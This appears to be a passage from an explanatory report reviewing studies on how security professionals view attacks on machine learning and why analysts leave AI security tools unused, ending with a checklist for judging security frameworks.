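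Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed only 12 professionals, recruited through an alumni message board and a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. The answers may therefore be about three years older than the paper. Five of the 12 had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects, but with so few people, the true share could be from 19% to 68%.

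Professionals with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on AI. Two tests of this link gave p-values of 0.017 and 0.035, compared with 0.101 and 0.056 for a background in machine learning. Kakkad and colleagues conclude that worry is linked to a security background but not to a machine learning one, though 0.035 and 0.056 are close. They also ran six tests, and a common correction for multiple tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, which neither security result would meet.

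The link is still plausible because Grosse and colleagues similarly found, in a larger sample, that people who knew more about attacks on AI were more concerned about them. Neither study shows that training causes the concern, since people who are already worried may seek out training.

About two-thirds of the 12 professionals thought security measures would affect a model's accuracy more than its speed or general performance. The earlier results on adversarial training give some support to this concern. Among non-technical factors, the professionals rated ethics the most important, then convenience, then money. However, people may be reluctant to rank money above ethics in a survey, and a hospital's finance director might rank these factors differently.

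In a separate part of the study, 15 students tried two security exercises, one of which involved poisoning a bakery's chatbot. Afterwards, more of them saw a connection between machine learning and security. The students and professionals answered different questions, so the study can't directly compare industry with academia, despite its title. Such exercises may be a cheap way to teach the missing skills. None of the professionals mentioned them as a way to keep up with attacks on AI, and most relied on social media. But ten of the students already specialised in information security, and each received $50 for an hour, so busy machine-learning engineers might be harder to attract.

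### Why do security staff leave AI tools unused?

Slavova and Zhauniarovich studied a large international financial organisation that already had AI security tools and its own data scientists to improve them. An informal poll suggested that few security staff used the tools. To find out why, the researchers interviewed 15 people, including security analysts, data scientists and managers.

The main obstacles were human and organisational. Analysts didn't trust the tools' results and couldn't see the reasons behind them. Some worried about their jobs. Analysts also had no effective way to tell the data scientists when a tool was wrong, and the data scientists didn't always understand security work well enough to build what was needed.

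Trust, explanations and the number of alerts affect one another. Suppose a team receives 100 alerts a day that each take ten minutes to check, and an AI tool labels 60 of them harmless.

| How the team treats the 60 "harmless" alerts | Checking time a day |
|---|---|
| Checks them all again, because it doesn't trust the tool | 1,000 minutes |
| Checks the tool's reasons, at three minutes each | 580 minutes |
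| Ignores them | 400 minutes |

The tool saves no time if the team doesn't trust it. Good explanations would save seven hours a day. Ignoring the 60 alerts would save ten hours, but the team would miss any real attack that the tool had mislabelled. A persuasive but wrong explanation could also cause the team to miss an attack, so the team should still check some of the alerts in full.

Slavova and Zhauniarovich recommend simpler explanations designed for analysts, career mentoring to reduce worries about jobs, better feedback, and joint training for analysts and data scientists. These proposals fit the problems people described, but the study doesn't test whether they would increase use, and another organisation might have different problems.

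Practitioners can also be right to leave a tool unused. Slavova and Zhauniarovich warn that research on adoption tends to assume that new technology is beneficial. They use innovation resistance theory, which also recognizes good reasons to refuse it, such as poor value, high risk or a bad fit with existing work. On the Swedish cyber range, one of the AI defenders left the network worse off than doing nothing would have, so analysts would have been right to distrust it.

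Their review of earlier research includes other reasons on both sides. Eleven people in South Africa reported that AI increased automation and reduced false alarms. Nine experts on Qatar's banks described difficulties with regulation and tools that didn't work with older systems. Older systems are likely to be a problem for hospitals too, since some medical devices stay in use for many years.

In *Cybersecurity Specialists’ Perspectives on the Use of Generative AI in Professional Practice*, Lindström, Martucci and colleagues asked 11 specialists how they worked, how they used generative AI and what would make it safe and effective in their jobs. The specialists also took part in an experiment with common security tools, which helped the researchers discuss the features future AI tools would need. Asking specialists before building a tool could prevent some mismatches like the one at the financial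 organisation. But people can't always predict what they will use, so developers would still need to watch them work with an early version.

Staff may also avoid a tool if they expect to be blamed for its mistakes. Participants at NIST's workshop described human oversight as the current standard for accountability in AI, but they hadn't settled who should be responsible for the results. If an analyst approves a wrong recommendation after two minutes with an unexplained score, it seems unfair to hold only the analyst responsible, because the vendor chose what the tool displays and a manager decided how many alerts one person should handle. An organisation should agree on who is responsible for mistakes before the tool goes live, while nobody has one to defend.

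### A checklist for judging a framework

A team can answer most of these questions in an afternoon, although the fourth requires a small trial.

1. Does the framework cover the team's actual problem: protecting its AI, using AI for defence, or stopping attackers who use AI?
2. Who assessed it, and did those people write it or sell something connected with it?
3. Has an organisation of similar size used it without the authors' help, and how many hours did that take?
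4. If two people apply it separately to the same system, do they find mostly the same threats?
5. Does it catch problems the team already knows about, including an AI tool with too many permissions?
6. What could a user get wrong, and how would anyone notice?
7. Does it make clear who owns each task and who answers for an error by the AI?
8. What will the team measure after six months to decide whether to keep it, such as planted attacks caught or hours spent on false alarms?
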